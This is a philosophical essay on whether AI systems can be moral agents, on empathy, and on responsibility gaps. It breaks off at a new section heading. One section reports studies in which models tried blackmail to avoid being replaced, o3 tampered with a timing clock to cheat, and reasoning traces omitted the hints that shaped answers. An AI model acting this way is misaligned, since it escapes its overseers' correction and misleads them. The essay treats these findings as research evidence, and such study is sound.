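If a reason governs a judgement, the judgement should stay the same when the question is reworded. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this in a 2025 *PNAS* paper by comparing people's decisions in moral dilemmas with those of language models from GPT-4o's generation. They found that the models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they were more inclined to favour doing nothing over acting.

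Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". A model with this bias may answer "no" both when asked whether Ethan should report the family from the cat rescue and when asked whether he should keep quiet, though he can't follow both answers. People didn't show the same bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases.

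The "no" bias is stronger evidence than the omission bias that moral reasoning doesn't govern the models' verdicts. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, so a preference for inaction might reflect a moral view, even if the models take it too far. But the "no" bias makes verdicts change with the grammar of the question, which no moral view could explain.

Newer models may have lost these biases, but Zhu and Lazar did not retest for them. In Lazar's follow-up with 1,000 cases, irrelevant details hardly changed which features newer models listed, but he didn't compare the models' verdicts. Similar problems had not disappeared by 2026. Zhu and Lazar cite a study from that year in which Shaw and colleagues found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

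### What models say is right and what they do

A model's moral judgement might be stable and still have no effect on its actions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Telling models not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

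METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap in 2025 when it gave programming tasks to OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by tampering with the clock that timed its program. When METR asked it afterwards whether its actions had matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. So o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but this had not prevented it from cheating.

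A model that does what it judges to be wrong could still be a moral agent. People also do things they believe are wrong, and we blame them partly because they knew better. But a person's belief that stealing is wrong also stops her from stealing on many other occasions. Researchers would need to know how often a model's judgement that an act is wrong prevents the act, and whether the act becomes more common when something interferes with that judgement.

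Staged scenarios have their own weaknesses. Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, and a model may treat such a neat plot as fiction. Developers have replaced all these models. The blackmail scenario is also now famous, so a newer model might pass it by recognising it. Real incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, are less artificial, but researchers can't easily repeat them with one fact changed.

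### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Researchers cannot always learn why a model acted by reading its thinking trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. The other traces gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had helped to produce it.

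Sarma considers this unavoidable, because the same process generates both the reasoning and the conclusion. But a model generates its conclusion after its reasoning, from text that includes that reasoning, so what it has written can affect what it does next. Writing out the steps often lets a model solve a hard arithmetic problem that it would otherwise get wrong. In a moral case, the written reasoning may also change the conclusion, or it may only justify one that the model would have reached anyway.

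The results from *MoReBench* can't show which of these happens. Across 14 models, those with better traces tended to have better final answers, with a correlation of 0.47 after correcting for length and 0.21 without the correction. With so few models, even the higher correlation could easily be chance. A perfect correlation would still show only that models that write good traces also write good answers.

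People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings. None of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. An inaccurate explanation therefore doesn't show that someone never acts for reasons, but it does mean researchers need other evidence of what those reasons are.

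### Finding the reason that made the difference

Haas and colleagues propose changing the details of written questions. Researchers could also change the details of an agent's task and watch what it does. Suppose an agent that handles adoption forms reports a family to social services and writes that it did so because the children are going hungry. A tester could change the form to say that the children are well fed, and check whether the agent stops reporting the family. She could also restore the original form but remove the instruction to report concerns, or make reporting cause the agent to miss a deadline. If the agent still reported the family only when the children were hungry, she could rule out the explanation that it was just following an instruction or trying to score well on punctuality.

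She could also interfere with the reasoning, for example by deleting the sentence about hunger from the trace before the agent continues. If the agent reported the family anyway, that sentence probably wasn't needed. The information might still have affected the agent in some other way, since the form would still be part of its input. To check this, she could suppress the model's internal representation of hunger and see whether the agent still reported the family, if she could do so without damaging everything else.

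Tests like these can show which considerations control an agent's behaviour and how much pressure it takes to override them. That would be good evidence of reasons-responsiveness, and of moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense. The sociopathic soldier would fail, because his treatment of prisoners depends on his orders and not on what happens to them. If an agent passed, Purves and colleagues could still deny that it regarded the children's hunger as a reason. A functionalist would answer that to regard something as a reason is to be disposed to respond to it in these ways. Other philosophers would ask whether the agent cared about the children.

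## Whether moral agency requires empathy or feeling

Someone who complains that the adoption agent doesn't care about the hungry children might mean that it doesn't know how they feel, that it feels nothing on their behalf, or that it has no wish to help them. People call all of these a lack of empathy, but a person can lack one of these capacities and have the others. It is much more plausible that language models know how someone feels than that they feel anything on that person's behalf.

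### Kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. Affective empathy is an emotional response that fits the other person's emotion or situation. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard 2013) gives the example of feeling compassion for a friend who is crying because her dog has died. The compassion is an appropriate response to the friend's grief, though it is a different emotion.

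Concern means being moved to help. Bollard treats it as a form of affective empathy, but a person can have either without the other. *The Nature of Empathy* distinguishes concern for another person from the empathiser's own distress. A passer-by who feels sick at the sight of an injured cyclist may hurry away to stop feeling sick. A paramedic who has attended hundreds of accidents may feel very little and still be determined to save the cyclist's life.

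Current language models display cognitive empathy, at least in a functional sense. If a user writes that she's fine and has just finished packing up her late husband's clothes, a good model will infer that she isn't fine. Stahl would deny that the model understands her, for the reasons he gives about meaning in general.

We have much less reason to think models have affective empathy. A model can write "my heart aches for you", but it learned such phrases from people who felt what they described. Misselhorn thinks designers can model an emotion's function without its felt quality, and that machines so far feel neither compassion nor guilt.

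If concern means being disposed to notice what would help someone, and to do it even when something else would be easier, a model can have some concern, and researchers can test how much. If it means minding what happens to that person, a model that feels nothing has none.

### How people rate an AI system's empathy

People saw empathy in machines long before language models existed. This tendency is called the "ELIZA effect", a name Freire and colleagues trace to an early and much simpler chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum.

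In four experiments published in *Communications Psychology* in 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht had 556 people read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, with replies from an AI model and from humans. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them in about two-thirds of comparisons. This held even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders, or when the researchers revealed who had written each reply.

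Matan Rubin and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result the same year, in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Participants described their own emotional situations and received replies that an AI model had written. Those who were told that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. Ratings fell if participants suspected that the person had used AI.

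The two results are compatible. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, while Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the label. Readers can prefer a well-written reply even when they know an AI wrote it, and still value it less than the same words from a person. Ovsyannikova's raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles, not their own.

Both teams measured readers' impressions. In Rubin's studies the ratings changed even though the same system wrote the replies, so they aren't evidence of what that system felt, if anything. They do suggest that people in distress want somebody to have felt something, as well as to have described their feelings accurately. A person may reasonably want this from a friend, but that doesn't mean a moral agent has to provide it.

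### Véliz's moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent. It would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, and it might also insult or betray people, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble such "moral zombies" in some respects, because they make decisions about jobs and prison that people used to make, and she argues that they could not be moral agents either.

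1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone.
2. To treat that fact as a reason, it must understand what being hurt is.
3. Only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms aren't moral agents.

If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like. But for a machine that has felt nothing, she thinks, "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers attached.

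Véliz concedes that she can't prove premise 4, but adds that she can't prove it about rocks either. Premise 3 is more contentious. It leads her to reject Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. She thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience, so any explicit ethical agent would have to be a full one.

Her predictions about behaviour have proved inaccurate. Like Purves and colleagues, she expected machines to follow lists of rules, and she warned that a rule against making people cry would give the wrong answer about vaccinating children. Language models handle that case correctly. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Users now change models' answers by giving reasons, although bad reasons can also work. None of this refutes premise 3, because a zombie by definition behaves exactly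 as a person would, so no mistake could distinguish it from one.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that how pain feels is only part of what there is to know about it. A being that didn't know how pain feels could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations and how to fulfil them. It could also explain in its own words why an act was wrong and apply the explanation to a new case. The philosopher Alison Hills lists both abilities as necessary for moral understanding.

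Semler adds that our own feelings are a poor guide to lives unlike ours. Someone who has been sad doesn't necessarily understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise them for suggesting that they do. People can understand why it's wrong to make an octopus suffer even though nobody can imagine what suffering is like for it.

The octopus example supports Semler's argument less than it seems to. People who worry about octopuses assume that what an octopus feels is bad for it in roughly the way pain is bad for them, and they know from their own lives how bad pain is. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are all conscious. She calls her claim partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, and she asks her opponents to explain what a little experience would add.

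Feeling may matter to moral agency because it provides first-hand evidence that pain is bad. A woman who burns her hand doesn't need anyone to tell her this. A being without feelings would have to take other people's word for it, much as someone with no sense of smell has to ask a friend whether the milk has gone off. But if the friend says it has, that person has an excellent reason to pour it away and can act for that reason. Second-hand knowledge of pain may give a being less understanding, but Véliz needs to show that it gives too little to act on.

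### Consciousness, praise and blame

In *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma starts from two capacities much like Hart's, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and thinks both presuppose consciousness. He also argues that praise, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame, which would mean that nobody could punish a machine that can't suffer.

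But if a drunk driver kills a child and dies in the same crash, the child's parents may blame him for years, although he will never feel ashamed. Himma could reply that the driver was capable of shame when he got into the car. That is true, but the example still shows that blame can be appropriate when it cannot make the person blamed feel anything, so Himma needs another reason why the capacity for shame matters. Semler accepts that praising an unconscious agent to make it happy would be pointless, but she thinks the agent could still deserve praise if it helped a stranger because that was the right thing to do.

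### The sentimentalist argument

Véliz calls her view of moral agency Humean. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that some passion must. He was one of the sentimentalists, who explain morality by our emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, they originally asked a psychological question, namely which feature of human nature explains why we approve of something or blame someone.

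Suppose two people watch a man beat his dog. They agree about how hard he hit it and how much it suffered, but only one of them is horrified. A sentimentalist may say that her horror is at least part of her judgement that the beating was wrong. If so, a machine without emotions could report which acts people call wrong, but could not itself judge an act to be wrong.

Raffaele Rodogno, whose argument Semler discusses, makes a similar claim about the concept of wrongness. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She can use colour words correctly in most sentences, but she can't grasp why blue should be calming, because that depends on how blue looks. Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions would have the same trouble with "wrong". Semler replies that the blind woman surely has the concept of red, even if she is missing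 something, and that she can learn both that blue calms people and why it does.

The evidence for the sentimentalists' claim is also weaker than its intuitive appeal suggests. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient. Empathy can even distort a judgement, since people tend to feel more for those close to them. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, discusses this objection, which comes from Jesse Prinz, but still finds it plausible that empathy makes an important difference to what people judge to be wrong. Empathy could influence a judgement without being part of it, for instance by drawing people's attention to the victim.

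Hume's point about motivation is harder to answer, because knowing that an act is wrong won't stop someone who doesn't care. Semler responds that we can define a desire by what it does. A teacher who wants a marker will look for one, even if she has no feeling of wanting it. In the same sense, a machine could want people to be well off. The models that called blackmail unethical and then tried it show that a moral judgement can fail to motivate. But people with normal emotions also do what they believe is wrong, so the models' behaviour doesn't show that a lack of feeling was the cause.

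### The comparison with psychopaths

Psychopaths are the nearest human equivalent to a being that knows what others feel without sharing it. One psychopath compared hurting someone to squashing a bug. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopaths with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which covers emotional traits, such as a lack of remorse, and antisocial ones, such as impulsiveness. Bollard describes a study in which Blair and colleagues gave stories to 25 psychopaths and 25 other people of similar age and IQ. To explain the characters' behaviour, participants had to infer what the characters were thinking, and the psychopaths did just as well. In another study, psychopaths correctly picked out pictures of moral violations, but their brains' emotional circuits didn't respond as other people's did.

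The case of psychopaths seems to support the view that moral agency requires affective empathy. Psychopaths can say which acts are wrong, but they don't seem to care. Véliz cites Neil Levy, who argues that they aren't full moral agents because they can't appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons. By the same argument, a language model without affective empathy would apparently not be a full moral agent either.

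However, philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths lack moral agency. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents who understand that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Their moral judgement may not even be impaired. In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen reports that researchers are increasingly abandoning emotional explanations of such an impairment because psychopaths seem to make proper moral judgements in studies, though he then reassesses those findings.

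Psychopaths have other problems that could explain their conduct. They find it hard to stick to realistic goals or think about consequences, and they often harm themselves as a result. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is impaired, so theories that base morality on reason can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalism can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds the evidence compatible with such theories. If they are right, an AI agent that planned well and felt nothing might not have the impairment that explains psychopaths' moral failings.

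Psychopaths also can't show whether sentience is necessary for moral agency, because they feel pain and pleasure. Véliz replies that she never claimed sentience was sufficient. She suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, citing evidence that those who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. That is a reason to look for a connection between sensitivity to pain and callousness, but a person who feels less pain is still very different from a machine that feels none.

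### Autism and the Kantian reply

For Kant, morality depends on reason. A person should act only on a principle that she could want everyone to follow, and her action has moral worth only if she does it because it is her duty. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) argues that the moral thinking of some autistic people supports this view over Hume's. She limits her argument to people with what the literature calls high-functioning autism. Bollard reconstructs the argument in four steps.

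1. Psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy.
2. Psychopaths are amoral, but autistic people are not.
3. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral.
4. What autistic people have and psychopaths lack is reverence for reason, and this is enough for moral agency.

One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic person who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the other person was upset and that something would help, but had to work out that it was touch. Kennett thinks Sinclair recognised the distress as a reason to act and was trying to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

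Bollard objects to the first step. In one study she describes, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough that they did, they responded emotionally and offered comfort just as often. In another study, autistic participants had difficulty identifying the feelings of people in photographs, but reacted as strongly as anyone else once the researchers told them what those people were feeling. These studies are limited evidence about a very varied group. If the pattern holds, though, autistic people have trouble recognizing what others feel, while psychopaths have trouble sharing those feelings.

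Sinclair's motive is uncertain too. Bollard points out that Sinclair may have acted from duty, from a wish to do what people normally do, or from sympathy for the person crying. Only acting from duty would be reverence for reason in Kant's sense.

So autism doesn't show that people can be moral agents without affective empathy, but a Kantian doesn't need autism to show this. Suppose the shop's chatbot is about to give a customer a false "Yes" about her parcel. It can work out, without any feelings, that if every shop did this, customers would stop believing what shops told them. A Kantian still has to show that this conclusion could stop the chatbot from lying.

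Kant himself gave feeling a role in human morality. He thought that certain natural dispositions make people receptive to duty. He also thought we should seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons despite the painful feelings they cause, because compassion can prompt us to do what the thought of duty alone might not. Bollard takes this to mean that affective empathy helps people notice when someone needs help. An AI agent might notice in some other way. If it reliably picked out the line about the hungry children, and reported it because that was the right thing to do, a Kantian could call it a moral agent even if it felt nothing. Studies of humans can't confirm this, because everyone in them, including the psychopaths, feels something.

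## The argument that AI leaves harms with no one responsible

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that an AI system can do harm for which no person is responsible, even if the system isn't a moral agent. His reason was that machines that learn sometimes do harm that nobody could have prevented or foreseen, and that blaming people for it would be unjust.

### Matthias's argument

Responsibility for harm from an ordinary product depends on whether the product works as people expect. A man who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With a complicated machine, the user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, and this passes control of it from the manufacturer to the user.

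Sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm, and society bears the cost. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. Her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks her view, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. If it now falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars.

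Matthias also describes a lift that learns to reduce waiting times but leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

His argument has six steps.

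1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some of the harm that learning machines do, their makers and operators lacked this control or foresight.
3. The machine can't be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for that harm.
5. Someone should be responsible for at least some of it.
6. So there is a responsibility gap.

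Matthias leaves premise 3 unstated and says little in support of premise 5. The lack of support for premise 5 matters more, because he has to explain why the child's injury is different from the loss of the vehicle in the sandstorm, for which nobody is responsible and nobody needs to be.

Critics reject different premises. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject premise 1 because they think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Goetze's proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for machines also conflicts with premise 1. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that premise 2 can be true but think better design could often make it false. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be culpable but reject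 premise 5 where everyone took reasonable precautions, as when a well-built bridge collapses. Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem.

### What makers can foresee

Premise 2 fits Matthias's lift better than it fits most language models. The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, so tests before installation can't cover everything it will do later. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so its developer can test the same model that customers will get.

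However, customers can type anything, and nobody can work out what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it. An AI agent may also run for hours before anyone checks on it. Matthias anticipated much of this when he wrote that the knowledge in a neural network can't be inspected directly, and that an agent acts out of its creator's sight.

The harder problem is deciding what a maker has to foresee. The lift company can't predict which executive will miss which meeting, but it can predict that some passengers will have a long wait. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help decide who is responsible.

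But someone can be to blame for a harm they couldn't specifically predict. A man who fires a gun into the air in a busy street doesn't know whom the bullet will hit, or whether it will hit anyone. If it kills someone, he is still to blame, because he had no good reason to take the risk. The lift company does have a good reason to accept an occasional long wait. So knowing the rate of error can satisfy the knowledge condition, and whether the maker is to blame then depends on whether the risk was worth taking.

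If it was, and the company took proper care, nobody is to blame for the missed meeting. Matthias would then be right about premise 4, but not because the lift learns. A vaccine doesn't learn, yet one that saves thousands of lives can harm one patient in a million without anyone being to blame.

### Weapons and war crimes

Premise 5 is much more plausible in war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, such as shooting prisoners who have surrendered. He considers three candidates and rejects them all.

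- The designers built the weapon to choose its own targets, so he thinks it unfair to blame them for its choices.
- The commander ordered its use but didn't control what it chose. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it becomes to blame him.
- Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. If engineers built one that could, it would be a moral patient with as strong a claim to protection as the soldiers it replaced, and sending it to war in their place would be pointless.

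Sparrow thinks an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, but Sparrow wants armies to give up these weapons.

When a human soldier murders a prisoner, his commander may have a good excuse, but the soldier can still be blamed. If a machine replaces the soldier and the commander has the same excuse, there may be nobody to blame. This is the strongest part of Sparrow's argument. The argument is weaker if the commander knew that the weapon often failed to recognise surrender, because he could have refused to send it.

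Sparrow's argument about punishment doesn't fully support his conclusion. Replacing soldiers with robots that can suffer may be pointless, but that doesn't show that such robots couldn't be responsible. Cogley calls the general worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. Sparrow's premise is hard to deny for present weapons, which give no sign of suffering.

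### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016) describes a related gap, which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. People who have been hurt look for a wrongdoer to punish, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots do more of the work, they will cause more of the harm, but they probably won't deserve retribution, and there may be no human who does either.

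Compensation doesn't solve this problem. The law can require the robot dog's manufacturer to pay the injured child's parents even if no one at the company did wrong, but it can't make an innocent engineer deserve prison. Danaher therefore thinks the retribution gap is much harder to close than a gap in liability. One danger is that angry people will blame a scapegoat.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* replies that the desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. That seems right, but Danaher's prediction could still come true, because a prosecutor may feel pressure to charge somebody even if the public's desire for punishment is unjustified.

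### Eight candidates for one bad decision

Most harm from AI involves more people than Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility. Fritz and colleagues follow a decision from the people who invent a learning method to the clerk or judge who uses the result. One of their examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.

Suppose a judge gives a man called Daniel two extra years in prison because such a program rates him as high-risk. The company trained it on records from a large city, but the court serves a rural county where far fewer people reoffend, so the program's ratings there are too high. Each of the eight candidates can offer a different excuse.

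- The algorithm developers invented a general method that other people also use to recognise speech or sort photographs. They had no control over its use in this court and no way to foresee the error.
- The software engineers built the method into a product for courts. They couldn't predict Daniel's rating, but they could have made the program warn users when a case differed from its training data.
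- The data scientists never made a decision about Daniel. But they chose the city's records, and they could have known that the ratings might be wrong elsewhere.
- The people who provided the training data include defendants and officials from earlier cases. Many didn't know that anyone would use their records this way, and they had no say in it.
- The court's managers chose the program without understanding how it worked. They could still have asked for a trial on local cases before using it.
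- The court system, as an organisation, controls what its judges use and could have required such a trial. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be to blame over and above its members.
- The judge may have had to consult the program, and didn't know how it calculated the rating. If she was free to depart from it, she controlled the sentence, and she knew that she didn't understand the number in front of her.
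- The program produced the rating, so it was a cause of the longer sentence. But it only turns facts about a defendant into a score, and has no grasp of what two years in prison would mean to Daniel.

There is no responsibility gap here, because the data scientists and the managers could both have discovered the problem with an ordinary test. The judge may also share the blame.

Now suppose they all did their jobs well. The company tested the program on the county's own records and corrected the ratings. The managers told judges how often it was still wrong, and the judge weighed Daniel's rating against everything else she knew about him. The rating was still too high, because of an unusual combination of facts that no reasonable test would have revealed. Everyone involved has a good excuse, and Matthias's argument depends on cases like this.

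Real courts have not always been so careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2016 investigation found that judges didn't fully understand how one such program calculated its scores, partly because the method was a trade secret. Fritz and colleagues cite research showing that a widely used program with 137 pieces of information about each defendant predicted no better than a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. A manager who chooses the complicated program anyway can't easily excuse herself by saying nobody could understand it.

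### The problem of many hands

In the first version of Daniel's case, several people are partly at fault, and it is hard to work out who they are and how much blame each deserves. This is called the problem of many hands, and it is older than the debate about AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens with identifying it in large organisations. Helen Nissenbaum discussed it in computing in the 1990s, and Ibo van de Poel and colleagues have written about it in engineering.

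The Therac-25 radiation machine is a standard example. An operator who had got used to ignoring its error messages failed to notice that it was about to overdose a patient, but whoever designed the messages was partly at fault for her habit. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

People may still have been to blame, since many of those involved could have acted differently. The software didn't learn from its patients, and better testing could have found its errors before the machine hurt anyone. Investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 likewise found several contributing causes, including design errors, poor training and organisational culture.

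More evidence can help with the problem of many hands, but it can't fill a responsibility gap. With a complete record of what everyone did and knew, investigators of the Therac-25 could tell who had been careless, although they might still disagree about how to divide the blame. In the second version of Daniel's case, they would find only that everyone had been careful.

A responsibility gap can nevertheless arise without machine learning, when several parties contribute to a harm. Suppose three public agencies pass along a man's record, and each shortens it in a way that is reasonable on its own. Together, the changes make a fine he has paid appear unpaid. If none of the agencies could have known what the others would do, perhaps nobody is to blame.

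### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that learning machines are only one of the causes.

A culpability gap exists when nobody is blameworthy for a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving a partly automated car. One company makes the car, others supply its software, the software may learn from other people's driving, and public agencies set the rules. Each party might have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that if such excuses become common, people will take less care and victims will find it harder to get compensation.

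A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. For example, a program may diagnose a patient with a serious illness, and the doctor who tells her may be unable to explain why the program reached that diagnosis. Even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody is to blame, the patient lacks an explanation that she could reasonably expect.

A public accountability gap concerns the explanations that officials owe the public. Someone who is refused a benefit can usually ask the caseworker why. When software makes the decision, much of the discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Virginia Eubanks found contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain errors in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare.

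An active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when people don't recognise their duties or can't carry them out. One example is a technology manager who believes that protecting users' privacy isn't her job. Another is a soldier who knows the laws of war but has too little training with a new weapon, or can't resist pressure from his superiors to misuse it.

Calling all four "gaps" can mislead, because only a culpability gap requires that nobody be to blame. The manager could easily have learned that she had a duty to her users, so her ignorance is no excuse. A public agency may also be at fault for signing a contract that lets a supplier keep its reasons secret. An active responsibility gap or a public accountability gap can therefore be a reason to blame someone.

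The classification shows why better technology may not be enough. A program that displayed its reasons would help the doctor, but it wouldn't persuade the manager to care about privacy. A gap can also arise without a machine that learns. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes swarms of rescue drones that behave in complex ways even though each drone follows fairly simple rules. Longo warns that unless organisations explicitly assign responsibility, the blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the system, who becomes a "moral crumple zone".

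### A claimed proof

In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga present a mathematical proof that some groups of people and AI agents can't have a legitimate system of accountability. The proof concerns groups whose members influence one another in a loop. For example, a trader may change his instructions in response to what two trading agents do, while the agents adjust to him.

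After a bad outcome, each member $i$ of the group gets a share of the responsibility, $\rho_i$. Tibebu and Shemtaga propose four axioms for these shares.

- Attributability: a member gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a member's share can't be greater than $\kappa_i$, the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a set minimum, so that the blame isn't spread too thinly to mean anything.
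- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They measure the autonomy of each AI agent by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how much of what it believes can't be inferred from what the supervisor believes. The lowest product among the AI agents in the loop is $\Lambda$. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that there is always some outcome that depends only on the loop's members, and that none of them can foresee it with a probability above $1-\Lambda$. In a loop with $n$ members, this gives

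$$1 = \sum_i \rho_i \le \sum_i \kappa_i \le n(1-\Lambda).$$

The shares of responsibility can't add up to 1 if $\Lambda$ is greater than $1 - 1/n$, a threshold called the accountability horizon. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In an invented trading example, $\Lambda$ is 0.621, so the shares could add up to as much as 1.137, enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents become more independent and $\Lambda$ rises to 0.70, the shares can't add up to more than 0.90, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If people review the AI agents' work but nothing flows back to the agents, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply.

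Attributability, foreseeability and completeness produce the contradiction, and they can conflict without any AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, killing him. The man is plainly to blame for the death, and the low odds don't reduce his blame to a sixth. Yet together the three would limit his share of the responsibility to a sixth, because the chance of death was one in six. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths would be missing.

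Responsibility also doesn't have to be a fixed amount that people divide. If two people push a car off a cliff, each may be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal rule of joint and several liability in support of completeness, but that rule can make each defendant liable for the whole of a harm that can't be divided, so the shares would add up to more than 1.

The limit on foresight is doubtful too. A trader who can't predict any single trade might still know from experience that the agents lose money on nine days out of ten. He could then foresee a loss with a probability of 0.9, however independent the agents were. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's underlying probability, but the limit of $1-\Lambda$ leaves it out. The proof fails without a reason to think this probability is small.

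The proof also assumes an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects, which removes most of the eight candidates in Daniel's case. Any engineer who built the trading agents or manager who approved them is excluded, unless they are part of the loop. But the proof allows AI agents to have shares of the responsibility. In the paper's medical example, which falls below the threshold, the loop contains one doctor and two AI agents, and the doctor's share can't exceed 0.825. If only people can be responsible, some of the responsibility in that example still belongs to no one.

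Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for a group to have caused the outcome collectively. Researchers would have to measure whether people in real loops lack the foresight that blame requires, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say the most useful next step is to measure autonomy in deployed systems.

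## Arguments that people can bear the responsibility

Some philosophers think the excuses Matthias's argument relies on are weaker than they look, because somebody chose to release the machine or give it the work. Others accept the excuses but argue that a person can take on responsibility for a harm without being to blame for it. A few doubt that AI changes anything important.

### Tracing harm to an earlier choice

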